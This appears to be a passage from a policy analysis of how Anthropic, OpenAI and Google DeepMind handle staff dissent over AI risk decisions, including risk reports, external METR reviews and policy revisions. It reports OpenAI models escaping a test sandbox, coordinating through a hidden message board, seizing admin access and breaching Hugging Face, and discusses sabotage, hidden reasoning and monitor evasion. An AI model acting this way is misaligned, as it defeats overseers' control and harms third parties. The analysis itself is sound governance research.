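OpenAI had some evidence for this judgement. In a test based on an earlier incident in which its models had attacked another company's systems, the previous model, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into forbidden targets 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. A researcher could still suspect that Astra had recognised the test, which would be scientific dissent. A researcher who argued that OpenAI should have halted all work on Astra until it had published a Critical standard would be alleging a policy violation. OpenAI could reply that the security rules it introduced in August were that standard. Neither announcement names the person who made these decisions or reports what the SAG recommended.

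OpenAI has since described the SAG's role more loosely. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company explained that a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use and from there to public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, whereas the 2025 framework made the SAG responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope. The difference may only reflect that the November post covers a wider range of decisions, including those about research. But a dissenter would want to know which decisions the SAG must still review.

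In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI is working on a framework to codify this. If staff can read the document before the run continues, dissenters could object while it is still easy to change course.

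### Google DeepMind's committees

Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff would draw up a response plan when a model came close to a "critical capability level", Google's term for a capability threshold. The plan would go for approval to one or more internal bodies, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Once a model reached that level, staff also had to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable. Google could make the model generally available only after the appropriate governance body found the safety case adequate. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

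Formally, the committees have more power than OpenAI's SAG, because a release depends on their approval. But the framework didn't specify which committee decides in a given case, who sits on it, or how to handle split votes and appeals to Alphabet's board. If the committee is mostly executives, the arrangement may work much like Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
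| Who advises | Internal experts, staff who comment and usually some outsiders | SAG | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or a designee | An internal governance body |
| Who is informed | Board and LTBT, after approval | SSC has access to the process and can demand reports | Not specified |
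| Who can reverse | Not specified, though the board has general authority over executives | The board; the SSC can halt a release | Not specified |

### Vetoes and minority views

Those closest to holding a veto are mostly executives and trustees. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree, so an officer who refused to approve a report could presumably hold up the decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can withhold its approval when the case depends on marginal risk.

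OpenAI's staff have a narrow power to stop work that is already running. If automated monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas in a dispute over a risk judgement it falls on the dissenter, who has to persuade the decision makers that the work is unsafe.

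A company has good reasons not to give every researcher a veto. If it employs hundreds of them, someone will probably object to almost every release, and a veto would let the most cautious person set its policy. The company could instead record serious objections and answer them, which would be much less burdensome and would leave the final decision with the executives. But none of the three frameworks requires this.

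OpenAI's records come fairly close. The company documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law, also commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. The invented researcher's objection would fit well there, since the case for release fails if a model with tools scores much higher. But OpenAI does not have to include the objection or attribute it to anyone.

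### Who can rewrite the rule

The people who apply a safety framework can also change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes each new version, with a log of the changes, by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation to leadership, which then decides, as it does for releases.

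Anthropic made its largest change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 of the RSP with version 3.0. In the executive summary of version 2.2, Anthropic had described the RSP as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends the industry-wide measures but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.0 also introduced the Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

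Anthropic still promises to hold back development and deployment if it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument.

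Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers together, and that careful developers who stopped alone would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

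Critics said Anthropic had broken a promise. Some recalled that the company's employees had said the RSP might change as they learned more, but never that it depended on what rivals did. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the new version in a list of grievances that thezvi discussed in October 2026, because it drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about the risk.

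The critics are largely right about what the old policy promised. In the current RSP, Anthropic describes the earlier commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the change followed the rules. But people who relied on the promise had reason to expect revisions to the tests and safeguards, and less reason to expect that Anthropic would drop the commitment to stop. GovAI says that whether the new policy makes catastrophe less likely depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

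The rewrite also changed what a dissenting researcher can claim. Under version 2.2, a researcher who could show that a model was capable of catastrophic harm and lacked adequate safeguards could report a violation, and the policy required Anthropic to stop. Under the current version, Anthropic must discuss the same facts in a Risk Report and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If the executives conclude that they do, the researcher has a scientific dissent but no violation to report. Some actions would still clearly break the policy, such as weakening the existing protections against biological misuse, which Anthropic promises to keep at least as strong as they are now.

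Smaller revisions can have a similar effect. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research, which depends on a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. A model would not cross the threshold if AI tools only kept the rate of progress steady by making up for a slowdown elsewhere, even a large one. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate might simply continue. A researcher who thinks such dependence on AI is already dangerous must now argue that the threshold is wrong.

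Revisions can also strengthen oversight. Two months after the rewrite, Anthropic authorised the LTBT to request external reviews of Risk Reports. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it thought the problem needed systemic or societal solutions. The law appears to have led OpenAI to address this risk again. Its Frontier Governance Framework now covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory.

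### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

Executives depend on staff to tell them what a model can do, so a reorganisation can weaken or strengthen dissent without changing who has the authority to decide. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The news came weeks after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining.

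OpenAI denied the central claim, and a spokesperson told TNW on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW added the denial to its article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

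According to TNW, nobody disputes that OpenAI assigned responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff within existing teams. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. People still disagree about whether Preparedness, organised this way, exists as a team.

The change did not alter who formally makes the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG recommends and leadership decides, and the Preparedness team never had a veto. But a single team with its own head can compare risks across subjects and take an objection to the executives as a group. TNW raised the concern that people inside the teams that ship the product are now responsible for the assessments. It also gave the argument for the change, that warnings can be filed and forgotten in a central team, while specialists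 who work beside the engineers may spot problems sooner.

The reporting line matters more than the team's name. If the specialists answer to the head of safety, as OpenAI says, they can object to a launch without contradicting a boss responsible for shipping it. OpenAI's decision to slow its training in August shows that someone there could still argue successfully for caution after the reorganisation, though TNW noted that the company had not said who made that decision.

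## What happened when staff disputed decisions made under company rules?

In October 2025, Anthropic published a risk report together with an internal team's critique of it. At OpenAI, leaders reportedly overrode staff objections in two disputes, one over calling the police about a user and one over monitoring models during tests. The public learned of those objections from newspapers, after a mass shooting and a security breach. In all three cases, the objectors seem to have challenged a judgement rather than accused anyone of breaking a rule.

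### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required a written argument about the dangers of misaligned models once a model reached a certain capability threshold. No model had reached it, but the company wrote such an argument for practice. It addressed "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant hidden flaws in code or corrupt its successors' training data. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible" for Claude Opus 4.

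The full report, which Anthropic (2025) finished on 26 October, relies on three claims about Opus 4: the model made too many mistakes on long tasks to carry out a complicated plan, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. The report then examines nine routes to catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. Anthropic also acknowledges a weakness much like the one in the invented biology test. The team was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full sabotage skills, and thought better prompts might noticeably raise the scores.

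Anthropic asked its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had not written the report, to review it. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the review under their own names. The team could read everything Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic also asked it whether the removals were appropriate. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman said the team checked the facts, analyzed many of the results itself and was "basically writing a critique".

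The internal reviewers agreed with the report's conclusion about the level of risk, and none of them asked Anthropic to withdraw a model. They disagreed with some of the report's framings, doubted its argument or evidence in places, and suggested improvements for later reports. METR, which reviewed the report from outside, also agreed that the risk was low.

A dispute over the reasoning behind a decision can still matter a great deal, because a company reuses its arguments. The case for Opus 4 depended partly on the model's limited abilities, and Anthropic expected that models in the near future might be able to subvert many of its tests on purpose. A gap in the reasoning that makes little difference for a weaker model could be dangerous with a more capable one. Internal reviewers are well placed to find the gap early, while everyone still agrees on the decision.

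The agreement may also have been weaker than it appears. Anthropic gave no probability because it did not think people understood how a catastrophe could happen well enough to agree on one. Two people who both call a risk "very low" could easily have probabilities in mind that differ by a factor of ten, and they would have no reason to notice until a decision depended on the difference.

Anthropic revised the report after the reviews, in coordination with both groups of reviewers. The edits mostly clarified the situation as it stood in the summer and did not add safeguards. But Bowman and colleagues wrote that the drafting and the reviews together had led them to substantially revise their threat models (their accounts of how a model might cause harm). This work also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models.

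One of those changes concerned the reasoning that Claude models write out before they answer, which staff and monitoring software can read for signs of trouble. If training penalises harmful-looking reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put some pressure of this kind on Opus 4, and it moved away from the practice with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. METR had questioned Anthropic about this pressure, so it is hard to tell how much the internal team contributed to the change.

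The report's appendix lists further measures that Anthropic thought would help. The most valuable may be automatic monitoring of nearly all internal use of its models. Anthropic estimated that this might reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten if the monitor could also stop a model. The company described the list as mainly a guide for its own priorities, so it is not a promise to do the work.

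Bowman and colleagues did not accept every concern in the two reviews. They believed more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but thought the subject was too timely to wait for "consensus on potentially thorny empirical and conceptual questions". They had a good case, since Anthropic had already released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover, and further discussion would have left the report more out of date. The reviews came out at the same time, so readers could see the unresolved objections.

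The announcement does not specify which concerns the team rejected or why. The authors largely agreed with the reviews, and a short reply to each remaining objection would have let readers judge those disagreements.

The review also came too late to affect the release of Opus 4, which customers were already using. Anthropic had already decided that the model was below the threshold, so its policy did not require the report and no release depended on it. That decision mattered more in practice, and the Stress-Testing team wrote a report on the evidence for it too. Anthropic shared the team's report with METR but left it out of the published risk report.

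The pilot also shows that a count of violation reports can reveal little about dissent. Anthropic told METR that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its policy related to sabotage risk, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). At the time, two Anthropic researchers were writing down their disagreements with the risk report.

### OpenAI's decision not to call the police

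The dispute at OpenAI in June 2025 was about the rule for when the company should report a user to the authorities, not about what a model could do or how well anyone had tested it. The experts on that question are people who assess threats of violence, and a wrong decision either way can harm a particular person.

OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. OpenAI considered referring the case to the Canadian police but banned the account instead. In February 2026, the user became the prime suspect in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people and injured 27.

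OpenAI's rule was to alert the authorities only if there was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", a spokesperson said in a statement quoted by the AI news site The Decoder. The company judged that the account did not meet this threshold. It kept the threshold high because it believed that reporting more users could cause unintended harm.

After the shooting, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that about a dozen employees had discussed the case and disagreed about it. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, some of them thought the messages indicated real-world violence and urged company leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) reports instead that the employees themselves decided not to go to the police. Both accounts draw on the *Journal*'s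 reporting. The Decoder also writes that management made the decision, which is the more likely version. The difference matters because, if the employees decided together, some of them lost an argument with colleagues and were not overruled by company leaders.

The accounts also leave unclear what the objectors believed. They may have accepted the threshold and thought that this user met it, or they may have thought the threshold was too high. OpenAI could have answered the first objection by asking a threat assessment specialist to re-examine the messages, but answering the second would have required a new rule.

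The objection to the rule looks stronger because the shooting took place about eight months after OpenAI banned the account. Even someone who had known in June what would happen could have argued that the danger was credible but not yet imminent. So the leaders may have applied their rule correctly, but it may have been a bad rule for this kind of case.

Both objections look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. If a company's reviewers see 5,000 accounts a year with similarly alarming messages, and one of those users later attacks someone, a rule broad enough to catch that user would also send the police to the other 4,999. Some of them would be writing fiction or going through a mental health crisis. Many would have done nothing wrong, and a visit from armed officers can itself cause harm.

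But experienced reviewers can do much better than a broad rule. If the staff had urged leaders to refer only ten cases to the police that year, and one had ended in a shooting, most people would think the nine unnecessary visits were worth it. To judge the decision fairly, one would need to know how often OpenAI's staff wanted to call the police, how often leaders refused and what happened afterwards. The news reports cover only one case, which reporters learned about because it ended in a massacre.

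The objectors also had little recourse after the leaders decided against them. OpenAI's 2024 policy on raising concerns, which was still in force, did not cover safety concerns that alleged no violation. Under the 2026 version, they could probably have gone to Compliance, but Compliance could have closed the matter if the leaders had read the messages and heard the arguments for calling the police.

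After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Canadian police to support their investigation. Altman apologised to the town in April 2026, writing that an apology was necessary "to recognize the harm and irreversible loss" the town had suffered. Local leaders have said OpenAI could have done more, according to Fortune. The apology does not establish whether the decision was unreasonable given what OpenAI knew in June 2025.

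### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to try to solve the test. OpenAI had several warnings beforehand. Some were events that staff noticed, though public accounts don't report anyone objecting to the tests at the time. Others were objections that people raised with the company's leaders.

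According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team saw a model using an improvised message board around 26 May, where copies of OpenAI's models were leaving notes for each other. The team also saw models reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI "knew in late May" about the escape, but it would be more accurate to say that one team at OpenAI knew.

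A month later, security responders also saw the message board. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to models moving through the internal network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff, rather than executives or the Safety Advisory Group, judged that the risk did not require stopping the test. There is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI disputed that decision at the time.

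OpenAI reacted more strongly on 5 July, after the models overloaded an internal software service. Responders discovered that the models had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the models' credentials and restricted what the models could do. OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The models began finding a new way out the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

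By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. The on-call responders had linked it to the test a week earlier. If this is right, whoever decided to restart the tests lacked an important fact that others in the company already knew. The leaders might have learned it from an employee's formal objection, but they might also have learned it from an ordinary incident report with a clear rule about who had to read it.

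OpenAI accepts part of the criticism, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It is separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave during training and testing. There is some justification for the cautious wording, because OpenAI did intervene on 5 July and the models got around the new restrictions within days. Stopping the test on 27 June might only have delayed the breach unless someone had also understood that the models were working together.

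OpenAI could have acted in May, and that might have mattered more. The models that found the new route in July had trained while the message board and internet access were available. If the team that noticed the problem in May had been able to get that training stopped, the later models might have had less practice at getting around restrictions.

### What OpenAI staff told executives

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the breach, concerned that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, who viewed the messages, reported this in a September 2026 *New York Times* story, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

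The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The two employees said the company introduced no additional security protocols. The headline's word "ignored" is not quite right, because the executives did answer, but their reported answer addressed the schedule rather than the monitoring the employees had asked about. A useful reply would have explained what monitoring was already in place, or why the executives thought a model could not do much damage even if no more was added.

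OpenAI's own report later gave some support to the employees' concern. The company had switched off certain safeguards during the tests so that the results would reflect what the models could do. But it concluded that the system-level guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. A monitor that only watches a test and alerts a person need not lower the model's score, so better monitoring would probably have had little effect on the accuracy of the results. OpenAI's plan after the breach includes more monitoring of this kind.

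The employees could still have been wrong about what would have prevented the breach. Existing tools raised an alarm on 27 June, and the people who received it let the test continue. More alarms would have helped only if someone had acted on them. Hearing the concern in the emails might have made the on-call staff more cautious, but nothing suggests that the executives passed it on.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said in response to the *Times* story that the company was committed to safety, took reports of security problems seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said that OpenAI had slowed some AI development. The two employees remained anonymous because OpenAI had not authorised them to discuss sensitive matters. Their anonymity makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether they also used the formal channels,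 or how closely their emails anticipated what happened.

OpenAI may have received a more specific warning. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, relays a *Financial Times* report that someone had warned the company its training methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". Early tests had shown that OpenAI lacked the right safeguards to block plans for getting around the limits of a test environment. Staff were reportedly "unsurprised" by the breach. A forecast of a specific type of accident, backed by test results, would be much stronger evidence than general unease about monitoring. But Newport's summary doesn't identify who gave the warning or make clear whether they were an employee. The staff's lack of surprise proves little, since people often remember having expected an event once it has happened.

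The later reviews were not designed to settle these questions. OpenAI promised in July that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee a thorough review (OpenAI, 2026), but it limited the August report to technical lessons. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to analyse the models' behaviour. They were to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June and the emails to executives, which became public only because the employees spoke to reporters.

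### Written down, answered and published

| | Review of Anthropic's pilot report | Police referral at OpenAI | Emails on test monitoring at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the objectors write it down? | Yes, in a signed review | Unclear; the reports describe a debate | Yes |
| What answer did they get? | Edits, and a statement that the team agreed with most but not all of it | A decision not to call the police | A reply about the release schedule |
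| Who made it public? | Anthropic, with the report | The *Wall Street Journal*, after the shooting | The *New York Times*, after the breach |
| Could it still have changed the decision? | No, customers were already using the model | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic handled its dissent best, but it also had the easiest case. It had asked for the critique, the reviewers agreed with the conclusion, and nobody had to delay a product. The OpenAI employees were asking leaders to make sacrifices they had not planned. This evidence is not a sound basis for ranking the two companies, especially since Anthropic chose what to publish about itself while journalists chose what to publish about OpenAI. If leaders at either company rejected an objection that turned out to be mistaken, outsiders probably would not have heard about it.

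OpenAI could hardly have published a debate about a named user's private messages, and publishing a description of gaps in its monitoring could have helped attackers. But it could have written down both objections and answered them internally. For the police referral, a page would have been enough to record what the objectors thought the messages meant, why the leaders disagreed and what further sign would have changed their minds. After the shooting, investigators could have read that page instead of reconstructing the debate from people's memories.

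The reviewers at Anthropic were also assigned to criticise the report, an advantage most dissenters lack. The researcher in the invented case works outside such a team and would have to volunteer the same criticism and hope that someone read it. In the pilot, Anthropic let its technical employees in general see the unredacted text, so others could have checked the argument too. Its 2026 policy guarantees the unredacted Risk Report to a smaller group.

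Anthropic has continued the internal reviews. When METR (2026) examined the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again gave METR a draft review by the Stress-Testing team. The practice would face a harder test if the team concluded that a risk was too high while executives wanted to release the model, and Anthropic had to decide whether to publish the review before the launch.

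## Can an outside party review a disputed risk judgement?

An outside organisation can review a lab's risk judgement if the lab gives it access, as Anthropic has done several times with METR. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about one risk but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. Such reviewers cannot reverse a lab's decision, and a dissenting employee has no right to start a review.

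### When Anthropic must get an external review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires external review of a Risk Report only if two conditions hold. First, the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Second, the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the report's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can each decide that the second condition is met.

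The LTBT can also request an external review of any Risk Report, or of a single section, whatever the model's capabilities. The review may be public or private, and the policy doesn't specify who chooses. In all other cases, a review is optional. Anthropic wants to make public reviews a regular practice but calls this an experiment, because there are no established organisations or procedures for it.

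Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the LTBT must approve them. They need experience with tests for dangerous abilities, including how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the people doing the work or their superiors. Those people also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. To encourage candour, Anthropic says it will avoid teams whose success depends entirely on working with it and similar companies. These are good rules, but they may leave few candidates because AI safety testing is a small field.

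Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the RSO have approved the report by then, so the review would not affect their decision unless they or the board reopened it. Anthropic hopes to have external reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and may require this later.

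The reviewers must say whether they disagree with any of the report's key claims and why. They also assess the evidence, reasoning and redactions, and whether anything missing from the public version matters to their disagreements. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The policy does not require Anthropic to respond.

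The firm that does Anthropic's annual procedural review could confirm that the company had appointed a qualified outside expert and sent the report on time, but would not assess whether the expert's criticisms were correct.

### Can a dissenting employee start a review?

An employee can't order either kind of review. Anthropic does point out that employees who see the unredacted Risk Report can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Such an objection could lead to a mandatory review, but only if the model is also highly capable.

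The researcher in the invented case could not use that route. The complaint is about a biological weapons test, and a model can be dangerous in biology without being able to automate AI research. But the LTBT receives staff comments on the draft Risk Report, so the researcher could use a comment to ask for an external review of the biology section. The LTBT could then request one even if the executives saw no need for it.

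In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that the LTBT had not used this power on the August 2026 Risk Report and thought it should at least do so for the next one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* lists an external review first among the things that would settle the questions raised by the August report.

METR was already examining parts of the report, so the trust may have thought a request unnecessary. But METR's published reviews of the August report cover misalignment and automated research. A review of the weapons sections would also have been valuable, because Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give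 relevant attackers significant help, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. An outside biosecurity expert could have judged whether the change made sense.

### A risk judgement based on 16 staff

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". The risk is that a model that could do research on its own might rapidly speed up progress in a dangerous field, or in AI itself. In the report's summary, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far from" being able to fully automate the necessary work. In the body, Anthropic made the weaker claim that the model was not at that point or very close to it.

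Anthropic's conclusion about risks from automated R&D depended mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's models scored near the top on most of its tests of autonomous work, so it could no longer learn much from those tests and asked the people who used the model.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 percent. Five of the 16 participants initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported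 that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

METR thought the range of answers was a significant problem. All 16 people could have believed the model had a 40 percent chance of soon replacing a junior researcher, which is not very low, and the survey would still have recorded 16 votes for "unlikely". Asking more people the same question would not have solved this.

METR also objected to the survey's wording. Anthropic had named the survey after ASL-4, a stricter tier of safeguards, and told staff at the start that their answers would be a main input to ruling that tier in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought the wording could nudge staff to understate the model's capabilities. It rated both the wording and the small sample as minor issues.

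Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which gave staff a chance to correct overestimates of the model but not underestimates. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also doubted that staff could judge a model's effect on their work accurately, because its own trials with software developers had shown how hard this is.

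One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted the missing answer as a no. According to METR, an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one did not directly answer. This mistake alone was too small to change the result, but it made the staff sound unanimous when they were not.

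METR's other significant objections were to the argument itself, and would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. One was that AI might speed up research dramatically before it can replace every researcher. If models did all the programming and experiments while humans chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enough to be dangerous. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, on the assumption that models would automate it first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

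### Why METR still agreed that the risk was very low

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It also had other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The model had also been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research.

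Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic published its judgement in February. An employee who objected then that the survey could not justify "very low" would have been right about the argument, even though the model turned out not to be dangerous in this way. The survey participants were especially able to object because they had seen the questions, which Anthropic shared with METR but not with the public.

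METR began the review on 6 March and gave Anthropic two versions on 27 April. One covered the Risk Report as it stood, and the other assumed two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would clarify that one participant had never directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements participants were asked to imagine. Because it expected these corrections, METR dropped two objections. The corrections would make the description of the survey more accurate but would not make the survey better evidence, and METR's main finding was the same in both versions.

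For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either an answer option for probabilities below 1 percent or letting people write in any percentage. It also suggested tracking measures like the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms or its spending on research, which might reveal an acceleration earlier. These suggestions would take little effort to adopt, and a dissenting employee could have made most of them before the report came out.

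### The two sabotage reviews

METR's two earlier reviews, of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, ended similarly. METR criticised some of the reasoning in the 2025 pilot report but accepted its conclusion. Like the internal reviewers, METR could read the text that Anthropic (2025) had removed from the public version. It still had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and it acknowledged that a company could have gamed the review if it had tried.

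For its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR received the unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. It again accepted the conclusion despite criticising parts of the argument. METR then reviewed a revised version that Anthropic sent it on 3 March.

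The agreement is mildly reassuring, since METR had more information than the public and reached the same conclusions as Anthropic. But these reviews are a better test of Anthropic's arguments than of how it would respond to serious disagreement, because it has not had to decide whether to use a model that a reviewer thought was too dangerous.

### Had the August models crossed the threshold?

METR came closer to disputing a risk judgement after Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also concluded, with less confidence than before, that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic included Claude's review of its misalignment assessment,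 but Claude is Anthropic's own model and no substitute for an outside reviewer.

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic invited METR into the company for 11 weeks to examine its claim that it had not reached a threshold for AI progress. The threshold is double the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much to the research, with automation plausibly a substantial cause of the increase.

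In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic could therefore have been right that the risks were low but wrong about whether its models had crossed its own threshold.

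The evidence was close to the threshold of a doubling. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess was about 80 percent. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

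Anthropic's August judgement may still have been correct. METR's estimate of a doubling is for October, while the Risk Report covered models up to 15 July, and the pace may have increased in between. The interval around METR's estimate also includes values well below two. A careful researcher at Anthropic could have taken either side in August without accusing anyone of misconduct.

A report on a model above the threshold needs an external review if Anthropic has redacted it significantly. Anthropic itself judges whether the model is above the threshold, so whether a review is mandatory depends on a judgement that the reviewer might dispute. In this case, Anthropic invited METR to review anyway. If it had not, the LTBT could still have requested a review, and that power is an important safeguard even if the LTBT rarely uses it.

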